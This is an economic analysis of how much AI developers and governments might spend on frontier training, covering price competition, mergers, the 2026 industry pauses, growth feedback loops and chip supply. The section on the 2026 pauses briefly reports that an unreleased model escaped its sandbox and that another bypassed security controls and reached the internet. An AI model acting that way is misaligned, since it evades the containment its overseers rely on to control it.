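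The price of a given level of ability has also fallen fast. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests had fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. These declines show that a model loses most of its pricing power within a year unless it can do something that newer, cheaper models can't. They don't show how much value developers keep, because part of the fall comes from cheaper computation and smaller models rather than thinner profits.

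Leads among the large developers are short too. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

GATE's default settings give a rough estimate of how much imitation costs the leader. Suppose AI can do half of all paid work, the best model's effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a free copy of each model appears after three months. In GATE, a tenfold increase lets AI do another 15% of tasks, so the leader's model can do just under 4% of tasks that the free copies can't. At today's pay, those tasks are worth about $1.9 trillion a year. For the other tasks AI can do, the copies push prices down towards the cost of running the model.

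If copies of the leader's model take three months to appear, and the leader keeps 20% of the value of the tasks that only its model can do, it earns about $375 billion a year, or 1.5% of the $25 trillion of work that AI can do. If copies take a year, it earns $1.5 trillion, or 6%. The break-even calculation assumes that the leader earns 5%, which corresponds to a lag of about ten months. Two firms competing for the leader's earnings would each spend $313 billion under that assumption, but $94 billion if the lag were three months.

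Followers also depend partly on the leader, because they can train their models on the answers of its better model, a technique called distillation, or steal its algorithms. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. A developer that pays for a larger run therefore also pays for some of its competitors' progress.

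But harsher price competition can also increase spending. When several firms have equally good models and thin margins, the first to pull ahead escapes the price war, so even a small lead is valuable. A firm far behind has much less to gain, because catching up would only bring it into the same price war. Competition is therefore most likely to raise spending among the two or three leading developers and discourage it among those further behind.

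Customers seem willing to pay a lot for the newest models even though cheap alternatives exist. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its compute costs fell as a share of revenue.

The chip shortage may explain part of this success. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because its Astra model was using so much compute. A company with more customers than it can serve has no reason to cut prices. Margins could shrink once there are enough chips to meet demand, just when developers would need the most revenue to pay for them.

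### Mergers and pooled compute

A merger reduces total spending in the contest but makes each remaining firm spend more. If two of four equal firms merge, total spending falls by 11%, from 0.75V to 0.67V, while each remaining firm spends 19% more. Prices would probably also fall more slowly, which would increase V.

The merged firm could also combine its chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic had at least 1 million. Together they would have had about 17% of the roughly 16 million then in operation worldwide. If the merged firm used the same fraction of its compute for a final run as OpenAI did, the run could be about 60% larger than OpenAI's. This is a one-time gain, and at recent growth rates OpenAI's own compute grows that much in about four months.

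Developers can rent a rival's compute without merging. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025, to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 held over half of the computing power in xAI's two main data centres, although xAI plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A developer that falls behind can thus recover some of its spending by renting its chips to a stronger rival, which makes building a huge cluster less risky.

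Companies could also agree in advance to join forces. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. No developer has yet done this for a rival, and it is unclear what would happen to the investors in one that did.

### Governments as spenders

A government can benefit from a model without selling it, because it collects tax on the extra output. The US federal government collects about 17% of national output in tax, and the United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it would receive roughly 4% of any increase in world output that was spread evenly. This is close to the 5% assumed for a developer. But a government can borrow at a real interest rate of perhaps 2%, whereas investors in a developer want a return of 15%.

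The difference in interest rates greatly affects how much distant benefits are worth today. In the earlier example, a developer would pay up to $0.6 trillion to bring full automation forward by a year. By the same calculation, the US government could justify spending about $1.7 trillion for the tax revenue, before counting any military advantage.

Fear of a rival state could raise spending further, since what is at stake is the difference in value between winning and losing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the need to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first as one reason against a halt.

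A national project that took the same share of US GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks would now cost about $125 billion a year, less than Meta alone plans to invest in 2026. A government could also pool the chips that companies already have. The AI laboratories of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together used perhaps 35% to 45% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's rough estimates. Pooling these chips would give a government about three times as much compute as OpenAI without buying any, but it would have to stop serving many of the customers who pay for them.

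Neither the United States nor China had publicly committed money on this scale by the end of 2025:

- The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, spread over several years, mainly for chip factories and research.
- President Trump announced the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, but private companies are paying for it.
- His Genesis Mission order of November 2025 told the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' computers and data for scientific research. An executive order cannot itself provide new money.
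- China set up a third national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, and an AI investment fund with 60 billion yuan in January 2025.

These sums support an industry rather than a single training run, but the Chinese state contributes more than its funds suggest. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese AI capex would reach up to 700 billion yuan that year, with the government supplying about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion). The government's share was still less than Amazon or Alphabet spent.

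### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 several developers slowed their own training for safety reasons. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its September post, *Path to Astra*.

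By 11 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Later that month OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them bypassed security controls and reached the internet. OpenAI says this pause put it at a real disadvantage to its competitors, according to *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

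Anthropic followed on 30 November. It postponed pretraining of its next flagship model from November until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research runs continue and will make up for part of the delay.

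Amodei wants US law to go further and make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors, except for safety work. He would also let regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He prefers such thresholds to a limit on computing power but gives no values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

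On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, the limits could change as safety methods improved.

### Why restraint is hard to sustain

If both firms in the contest halve their spending, each still has an even chance of winning, and its expected profit rises from 0.25V to 0.375V. But if only one firm halves its spending, to 0.125V, and the other maximizes its own expected profit, the second firm spends 0.23V and expects a profit of 0.42V. The firm that cut its spending expects only 0.23V, less than the 0.25V it would have expected without any agreement.

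Developers give the same reason for wanting common rules. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. A proposal discussed by Fudan University would have well-resourced laboratories in several countries suspend work together, with verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic itself encourages others to race by staying at the frontier.

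The higher profits also create a legal problem, because competitors who agree to slow down together might be forming a cartel. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. It also quotes Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, who argues that slower development would help the laboratories financially because each new generation of models costs so much more than the last. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. The safety concerns may still be sincere, but the financial benefit makes an agreement more attractive to developers than its stated costs suggest.

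### Lower spending or later spending

The pauses so far have mainly postponed spending. If the budget for the largest run triples every year, a six-week delay makes the largest run on any given date about 12% smaller, and spending reaches each later level six weeks late. The delay does not reduce what a developer would pay once training starts, because the finished model can do just as much work. The developer may even spend more, since it can add chips while it waits.

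A pause costs little when compute is scarce, because the developer can use the idle chips to serve customers. If the chips sat unused, a six-week pause on a $10 billion cluster would cost about $500 million at the first-year rate calculated earlier.

Even Amodei's longer slowdown would mostly delay spending. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. At a 15% required return, a one-year delay reduces the present value of a model's earnings by 13%, and a two-year delay reduces it by 24%. Investors would provide somewhat less money today for chips and data centres that AI companies could not fully use until later. Before he called for pacing, Amodei forecast that the industry would spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure (cited in Wachter and Wachter). A two-year delay would move that to 2030 or 2031.

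Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing on 19 November, and its investors showed no sign of alarm when it announced the delay. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought, because a broker recommended the shares and the company joined an MSCI share index on the same day.

Some of the proposed rules could reduce how much developers are willing to spend, as well as delay the spending. If a developer thought a regulator had an even chance of blocking a model after training, the model's expected earnings would halve, and so would the largest training run the developer could justify. With a waiting period before a model can be used to help build its successor, a developer's lead would compound more slowly, giving developers less reason to spend so heavily in the early years.

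A lasting limit on ability would have the strongest effect on spending. OpenAI suggests basing its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity improves fairly predictably with training compute, so such a limit would work much like a limit on effective compute. As algorithms and chips improved, developers could reach the limit for less money each year, and spending on the largest run would fall unless regulators raised the limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which would make the limit hard to enforce across the industry.

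Developers have accepted much weaker obligations from the US government. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones announced at the meeting limits the size or cost of a training run.

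## How economic growth changes the budget

AI investment can rise because it takes a larger share of world output or because output itself grows. A rising share can multiply spending within a few years, but the share has to stop well short of 100%. Growth has no fixed ceiling, but the fastest rate that economists seriously discuss is about 30% a year, less than half the rate at which the large cloud companies have recently increased their capital spending.

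### A rising share of a growing economy

Suppose AI investment starts at 1% of GWP and doubles every year, while GWP grows at a yearly rate g. The share then grows by a factor of 2 ÷ (1 + g) each year, which gives

> years from 1% to 25% = ln 25 ÷ ln(2 ÷ (1 + g))

In the table, GWP starts at $120 trillion. Once investment reaches 25% of GWP, it grows at the same rate as GWP. A dollar buys 30% more computation each year.

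| GWP growth | Years until the share is 25% | AI investment at that point | Time for spending to double afterwards | Growth in compute bought per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.9 | $35 trillion | 23 years | 34% |
| 10% | 5.4 | $50 trillion | 7 years | 43% |
| 30% | 7.5 | $213 trillion | 2.6 years | 69% |

If the economy grows 30% a year, investment doubles annually for only about two and a half years longer, but it is six times as large when the doubling ends. Once the share is constant, compute purchases at every growth rate in the table grow far more slowly than the fourfold a year that OpenAI achieved in 2024 and 2025.

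Revenue has the same limit. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* notes that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400%, which would take it past world GDP in 2028. Even at the slower pace reported for the third quarter of 2026, about 45% a quarter, it would exceed today's world GDP in about five years.

In May 2026 Epoch AI applied this reasoning to compute. Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole only while other companies still use many of the world's chips. After that, quadrupling their compute each year would require total capex to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

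How fast capex must rise depends on how fast computation gets cheaper. If the stock of chips is to quadruple every year, purchases of computing power must quadruple too, and spending must triple if compute per dollar improves at its usual 30% a year. But newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025 while the large cloud companies' capex rose about 70%, which suggests that a dollar bought nearly 60% more compute than the year before. If that rate of improvement continues, spending must grow about 2.5-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $39 trillion in 2031, which would be more than a quarter of GWP if the economy grows at its ordinary rate.

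Raising GWP growth from 3% to 30% a year, starting in 2027, would delay AI investment reaching a quarter of GWP by less than a year and a half. GWP would have to grow by 150% a year to keep AI investment's share constant. Faster economic growth can therefore prolong fourfold compute growth, but none of the growth rates in the usual forecasts could sustain it indefinitely.

Computing power would keep growing for some time even if capex stopped rising. Suppose purchases of computing power have grown 2.7-fold a year, equipment lasts four years, and capex then stays flat while chips improve by 30% a year. The stock in use grows by 80% in the first year, 55% in the second and 42% in the third, because each year's purchases greatly exceed the old equipment they replace. From the fourth year, it grows by 30% a year. Epoch AI likewise expects no sudden "wall" in AI progress if spending levels off.

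### The economic feedback loop

Revenue from AI could pay for larger training runs. A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion with the philosopher Toby Ord, quotes OpenAI's description of a cycle in which better models attract more users, users bring in revenue, and revenue pays for the next round of compute.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such loops would make AI progress speed up without any outside increase in money or staff. They describe each step by its elasticity, the percentage rise in its output when its input rises by 1%. If 1% more training compute makes a model 0.5% more capable, that step has an elasticity of 0.5. They multiply the elasticities of a loop's steps to get the strength of the whole loop.

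The table lists the elasticities they use, with values chosen here for illustration.

| Symbol | A 1% rise in | increases | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | algorithmic efficiency | yearly improvement in algorithms | 0.5 |
| a | AI capability | yearly improvement in algorithms | 0.3 |
| e | compute for experiments | yearly improvement in algorithms | 0.2 |
| k | inference compute used for research | yearly improvement in algorithms | 0.1 |
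| c | algorithmic efficiency | AI capability | 1 |
| t | training compute | AI capability | 1 |
| d | data | AI capability | 0 |
| y | AI capability | economic output | 0.3 |

Progress accelerates if

> a × c ÷ (1 − s) + y × (t + d) + y × c × (e + k) ÷ (1 − s) > 1

- **a × c ÷ (1 − s)** is the research loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. This loop needs no extra money. The division by 1 − s accounts for the effect of past discoveries on new ones.
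- **y × (t + d)** is the loop through training. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data. It could run even if algorithms never improved.
- **y × c × (e + k) ÷ (1 − s)** is the loop through research spending. Higher output pays for experiments and for AI systems that do research, and these improve algorithms.

With the example values, the terms are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.18. They add up to 1.08, so progress accelerates. If y is 0.1, they add up to 0.76 and progress slows unless money or staff increase for some other reason. The threshold for acceleration is a y of 0.25. Capability in this example rises in proportion to effective compute, so at that threshold a tenfold increase in effective compute raises output by about 78%. GATE's formulas imply a y of about 0.4 once AI can do half of all tasks, if there are enough digital workers and other capital.

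The research loop's strength of 0.6 matches a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They measure capability with an index that combines many AI tests, and find that research alone would sustain acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers report that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025, that is about 9% per point, or 0.6 of the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true strength may be lower. They also expect the strength to increase as models improve.

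Their condition assumes that spending on compute and data rises in proportion to output. Progress could therefore accelerate even if AI's share of GWP stayed constant, and a rising share would speed it up further for a time. The condition applies only at a given moment, because elasticities can change. For example, AI might quickly find most of the improvements to one part of an algorithm, then have little effect until it could improve the other parts.

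The mathematics comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In its model, discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research in all of them. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. In practice, growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. The 0.6 above describes AI that assists human researchers rather than replacing them, so it is consistent with this result.

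### One company's revenue and the whole economy

Output in this condition can mean GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. Cunningham and colleagues say that the loop through company revenue is clearly already operating, while AI's measured effect on GDP remains small. Their data allow a rough comparison of the revenue and GDP loops.

The paper cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute has grown at least 12-fold a year. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which implies a y of about 0.44. With the other example values unchanged, the total is 1.3, well above the threshold.

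For the whole economy, they cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which more than 5,000 executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over three years. If effective compute continues to grow 12-fold a year, this implies a y of about 0.001, and the economic loops contribute almost nothing.

The figure for companies is probably too high, because it attributes all revenue growth to better models. Some of the growth came from new customers finding uses for existing models, and from more chips to serve them. Most of the money that developers spend comes from investors rather than customers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest counting whatever extra budget a better model brings in, including money from investors. That budget depends on expectations and could shrink quickly.

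A single company's loop also depends on conditions that may not hold for a whole industry. One company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but if every developer tries to buy more, prices rise. A company also takes some of its new revenue from rivals, which then have less to spend. As AI companies take up more of their customers' budgets, the AI companies' revenue depends more on growth in the wider economy.

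A participant in the discussion with Ord suggested that if customers value AI by the human hours it replaces, a model that can do tasks twice as long would be worth only twice as much, even if it costs more than twice as much to build and run. The participant thought this was too simple, since a long task may be worth more than several short ones.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) finds that OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025 as the length of the tasks its models could do. Computation became cheaper, so spending on research compute grew more slowly than task length. If task length is used as a crude measure of the models' value, that value kept up with the cost of developing them, leaving aside the cost of running them.

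Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop, but do not explain why. One likely reason is that employers have to reorganise work around AI before output rises, and lenders then have to put some of the extra income into data centres that take years to plan and build. By contrast, an AI developer can test a better algorithm on chips it already has. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops outside algorithm research may take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for that research.

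Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* likewise argues that faster GWP growth will come some time after the AI capabilities that cause it. If so, growth comes too late to pay for the training run that first makes it possible to automate most work. Investors would have to fund that run with a larger share of existing output, based on what they expect the model to earn.

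### How fast the economy could grow

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to growth. Acemoglu expects it to raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years, according to Potlogea and Ho, while others think growth of more than 30% a year is plausible.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) bases its main argument for very fast growth on increasing returns. With existing technology, twice as many workers and machines produce about twice as much. But twice as many people also make more discoveries, so in the long run output more than doubles. Today an economy can turn extra output into machines but not directly into workers. If AI could flexibly replace human labour, the economy could turn output into workers too, and each round of investment would produce a larger increase than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument relatively strong because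 the same theory explains long stretches of economic history fairly well, though they acknowledge that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to get.

Very fast growth is possible even without increasing returns. If output is proportional to capital, and AI chips and robots count as capital, then

> growth = share of output saved × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

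The world saves about 27% of its income. At that rate, the economy grows 3% a year if each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year and 6% of capital wears out annually. To grow 30% a year with 10% of capital wearing out, because chips do not last long, each dollar of capital would have to produce about $1.50 a year, four or five times as much. Extra machines produce less and less when there are not enough people to operate them. Machines that could do all the work would remove this constraint, but it is uncertain whether they could make capital that productive.

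In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would greatly raise growth, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it by itself. AI is already improving quickly at research on algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that it could advance rapidly in such narrow, easily checked work without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Developers would then have better algorithms but little extra income to spend on training.

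**Bottlenecks.** Many economists who doubt forecasts of very fast growth expect the tasks AI cannot do to restrain it. Growth also depends on the speed of automation, as well as the strength of these bottlenecks. Under GATE's formula, automating half of all tasks over ten years would add 19 percentage points to annual growth by default, or 9 with strong bottlenecks. Automating them over thirty years would add only 6 or 3 points a year. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

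Potlogea and Ho now think bottlenecks matter less than they used to believe, but they favour moderate confidence about whether growth will exceed 30% this century. They find it hard to justify a probability below 1% or above 99%. Their evidence comes mostly from a model whose growth forecast for 2027 they reject.

So far, economic data from 2025 and 2026 look more like Acemoglu's forecast. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years, a little above Acemoglu's pace. GDP misses some of the benefit. In experiments cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that the value to users greatly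 exceeds the companies' revenue. But developers can spend that value only if customers pay them for it.

These surveys show that very fast growth has not begun. They are weaker evidence about an economy in which AI does nearly all work, because the case for 30% growth depends on AI replacing workers, and most firms do not yet use it that way.

Budgets depend heavily on which growth estimate is right. With AI investment at 1% of GWP, a 2% rise in world output adds $24 billion a year to today's $1.2 trillion. Ten years of 30% growth would raise that 1% share to about $16.5 trillion a year, compared with $1.6 trillion after ten years of ordinary growth.

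### What limits the share

Investment has to leave enough output for people to live on, but rapid growth makes a high investment share much easier to accept. If AI investment rose from 1% to 25% of GWP and other investment kept its present share, consumption would fall from 73% of output to 49%. At 3% growth, the shift would take less than five years, and people would end up consuming about 23% less than at the start. At 30% growth, it would take seven and a half years, and they would end up consuming nearly five times as much, despite the smaller share.

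But rapid growth also makes borrowing more expensive. Under GATE's rule, the return that savers require rises from about 9% when the economy grows by 3% to about 48% when it grows by 30%. A chip that loses a quarter of its value every year would then have to earn 73% of its price annually instead of 34%. A payment due in five years would be worth 14% of its face value today instead of 65%. These rates would affect long-lived buildings and power stations most, and would have much less effect on a training run that earns back its cost within a year.

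Real interest rates may also show what investors expect, because they should rise if people expect rapid growth. The economist Basil Halperin, one of Davidson's co-authors, uses them to argue that markets are either right that transformative AI is at least 30 years away or are overlooking about $1 trillion of profits, according to an unsigned summary, tmfnk's *VIP Basil Halperin* (2025). But low rates could also mean that investors expect large profits for AI companies and little change in the rest of the economy.

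AI also competes for savings with everything else that governments and companies want to finance. According to *The AI bubble's shaky math*, an opinion article in Arab News, data centres, clean energy and defence all draw on the same pool of savings, and this competition raises borrowing costs and delays housing and infrastructure. The article puts the US government's deficit at nearly 6% of GDP, about three and a half times what the five large technology companies are expected to invest inside the country in 2026. At 1% of GWP, AI spending takes about 4% of the world's saving, so it could still grow a great deal by outbidding other borrowers. At 25% of GWP, it would need more than nine tenths of all saving, leaving too little even to replace worn-out roads, houses and factories.

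Competition for savings would be stronger in a fast-growing economy, because automation needs other capital besides chips. Factories, robots and power stations would have to expand along with output, and some would earn a higher return than another data centre, so part of the extra saving would go to them.

**Investing in stages.** Investors may also limit the share by refusing to commit too much at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* recounts that investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. The paper argues that investors would rather increase spending tenfold, see what they earn and then decide whether to continue than commit to a thousandfold increase. If each tenfold increase takes two years, spending can grow at most 3.2-fold a year. If it takes three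 years because larger projects take longer to build, the limit falls to 2.2-fold.

Local opposition can also stop investors from spending money they have. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, which is small compared with the industry's annual spending.

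### Forecasts of a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how long AI progress would be delayed if spending grew more slowly. They measure progress by the time horizon, defined by the research organisation METR as the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months while compute also grew steadily. They assume that algorithms improve mainly through experiments that need compute. Under this assumption, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, the horizon would too.

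The next projection uses OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending through 2030, as reported in the press. In this projection, compute grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can do them with 80% success arrives seven years later than the old trend implies.

The effect would be larger if AI's share of GWP stayed constant. At 3% economic growth, compute purchases would eventually grow by 34% a year instead of quadrupling. By the same rule, the horizon would then double only about every two years and nine months.

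Whitfill and colleagues checked the rule on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes trained in nearly the same way. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, but the increase slowed for the largest models, so they do not consider the evidence decisive. Their forecast also leaves out the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress without more compute. It takes spending as given, so more capable models bring in no extra money. If the effect of better models on company revenue, and of revenue on spending, is as strong as it appears from the 2026 figures, OpenAI's forecast from 2025 may be too low.

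Other forecasters also expect compute growth to slow soon. One speaker in Epoch AI's discussion of AI in 2040 expected growth to fall below fivefold a year within about two years, and thought it probably already had. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. It also forecasts that developers will run short of training text, because newer model designs need several times as much data for a given active model size.

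Toby Ord predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+", but largely for technical reasons. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which could grow quickly because it started with little compute. He thought it had room to grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Letting models work longer on each answer has also improved results, but he expects the cost to limit how many customers can afford it. If each further improvement costs more to provide and brings in less revenue, the economic loop will weaken even while investors are willing to raise AI's share of output.

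## Chip supply and automated chip fabrication

If spending on AI chips grows faster than chip factories can expand, much of the extra money goes toward higher prices. A tenfold rise in AI investment would therefore buy much less than ten times as many chips, unless the chip industry had years to respond or AI helped build the factories.

### How much compute more money buys

The supply elasticity, e, is the percentage rise in the quantity supplied when the price rises by 1%. If e is constant, quantity is proportional to price to the power e. Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to price to the power 1 + e. Combining the two gives

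> quantity is proportional to spending^(e ÷ (1 + e))

The table shows the effect of a tenfold rise in spending.

| Elasticity | Number of chips rises to | Price per chip rises to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 times | 8.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 3 | 5.6 times | 1.8 times |

The formula applies to all buyers together, so a single developer can double its order at about the same price if other customers buy less.

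The elasticity of supply depends mainly on how long suppliers have to respond. Within a year, chipmakers can run existing factories harder and convert some production lines, and owners can keep old chips in service, but chipmakers cannot start and finish a new factory. Over five years, they can build new factories, and their own suppliers can expand too. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 over one year and 3 over five, and that computation per dollar also improves by 30% a year at constant demand. A tenfold rise in yearly spending buys 2.8 times as much compute if it happens within a year, and 21 times as much if it takes five.

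These elasticities are illustrative, but the lower one fits Davidson's forecast of chip production. If spending doubles every year and e is 0.5, the number of chips grows by 26% a year, close to his central figure of 25%. GATE models the same difficulty by making costs rise steeply as the planner tries to expand faster.

Supply did much better than this in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold. Given the usual 30% improvement in chip performance, that means the number of chips doubled, while capex rose by only 70%. Higher prices alone cannot explain this. Chipmakers had already ordered some of the capacity, and they could shift production from phones and computers to AI while AI still made up a small share of their sales. Memory makers had much less room to shift production in 2026.

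### The supply chain

The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes these machines, and it sold 44 in 2024. Each machine contains more than 100,000 parts, and some of the hardest to make, such as the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, have a single supplier. ASML can raise its output only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers can raise theirs.

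The machines go into chip factories, called fabs. *GATE* cites 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, and Davidson found estimates of two to five years. TSMC began building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Once a fab is running, an advanced wafer takes about three months to pass through more than a thousand steps.

The wartime munitions production that Davidson used as a precedent mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year. But Davidson notes in his *Takeoff speeds report* that much of that growth came from refitting other factories, which is impossible for the most advanced chips. Hiring may also limit how fast chip production can grow. TSMC's workforce grew by about 8% a year from 2009 to 2020, and Davidson doubted that its output could grow by 30% a year for long without faster hiring.

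Finished processors next need advanced packaging, which joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base. HBM is DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked in layers so that data can move in and out quickly. Packaging is easier to expand than chipmaking. TSMC roughly doubled its capacity for the main method in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025. New memory plants take about as long to build as other fabs, but manufacturers can convert existing DRAM lines to HBM sooner.

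Installing the chips takes little time once a data centre is ready. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave took about three months to go from chip delivery to first revenue in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. Constructing the building usually takes one to two years, and securing its electricity supply can take longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects that entered service in 2023 had typically waited about five years after requesting a grid connection. In 2025 the main makers of large gas turbines were already taking orders for delivery in 2028 and later.

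These stages partly overlap, but adding capacity at one stage doesn't help unless the others can keep up. For example, a memory shortage can leave packaging lines idle, and a power shortage can leave finished chips in a warehouse.

### Shortages and prices in 2026

Memory was the clearest shortage of the year. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports figures from the research firm Counterpoint for the third quarter of 2026. DRAM revenue was up 369% from a year earlier, to nearly $200 billion, while shipments were up only about 4%. These figures imply that the average price rose about 4.5-fold and that the elasticity of supply was about 0.03. If shipments had instead grown by 4% in every quarter, or 17% over the year, the elasticity would still be only about 0.1.

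This is partly because memory makers have prioritized HBM. HBM needs more wafer area than ordinary DRAM for the same amount of storage, so total shipments can stagnate while factories run at full capacity. The calculation therefore understates how much the supply of memory for AI chips grows when prices rise.

DRAM contract prices were still rising at the end of the year, but more slowly. TrendForce put the increases at about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, which together make prices about three times as high as in the first quarter. The slowdown is weak evidence that supply has caught up, because it partly reflects customers' exhausted budgets and price caps in long-term contracts.

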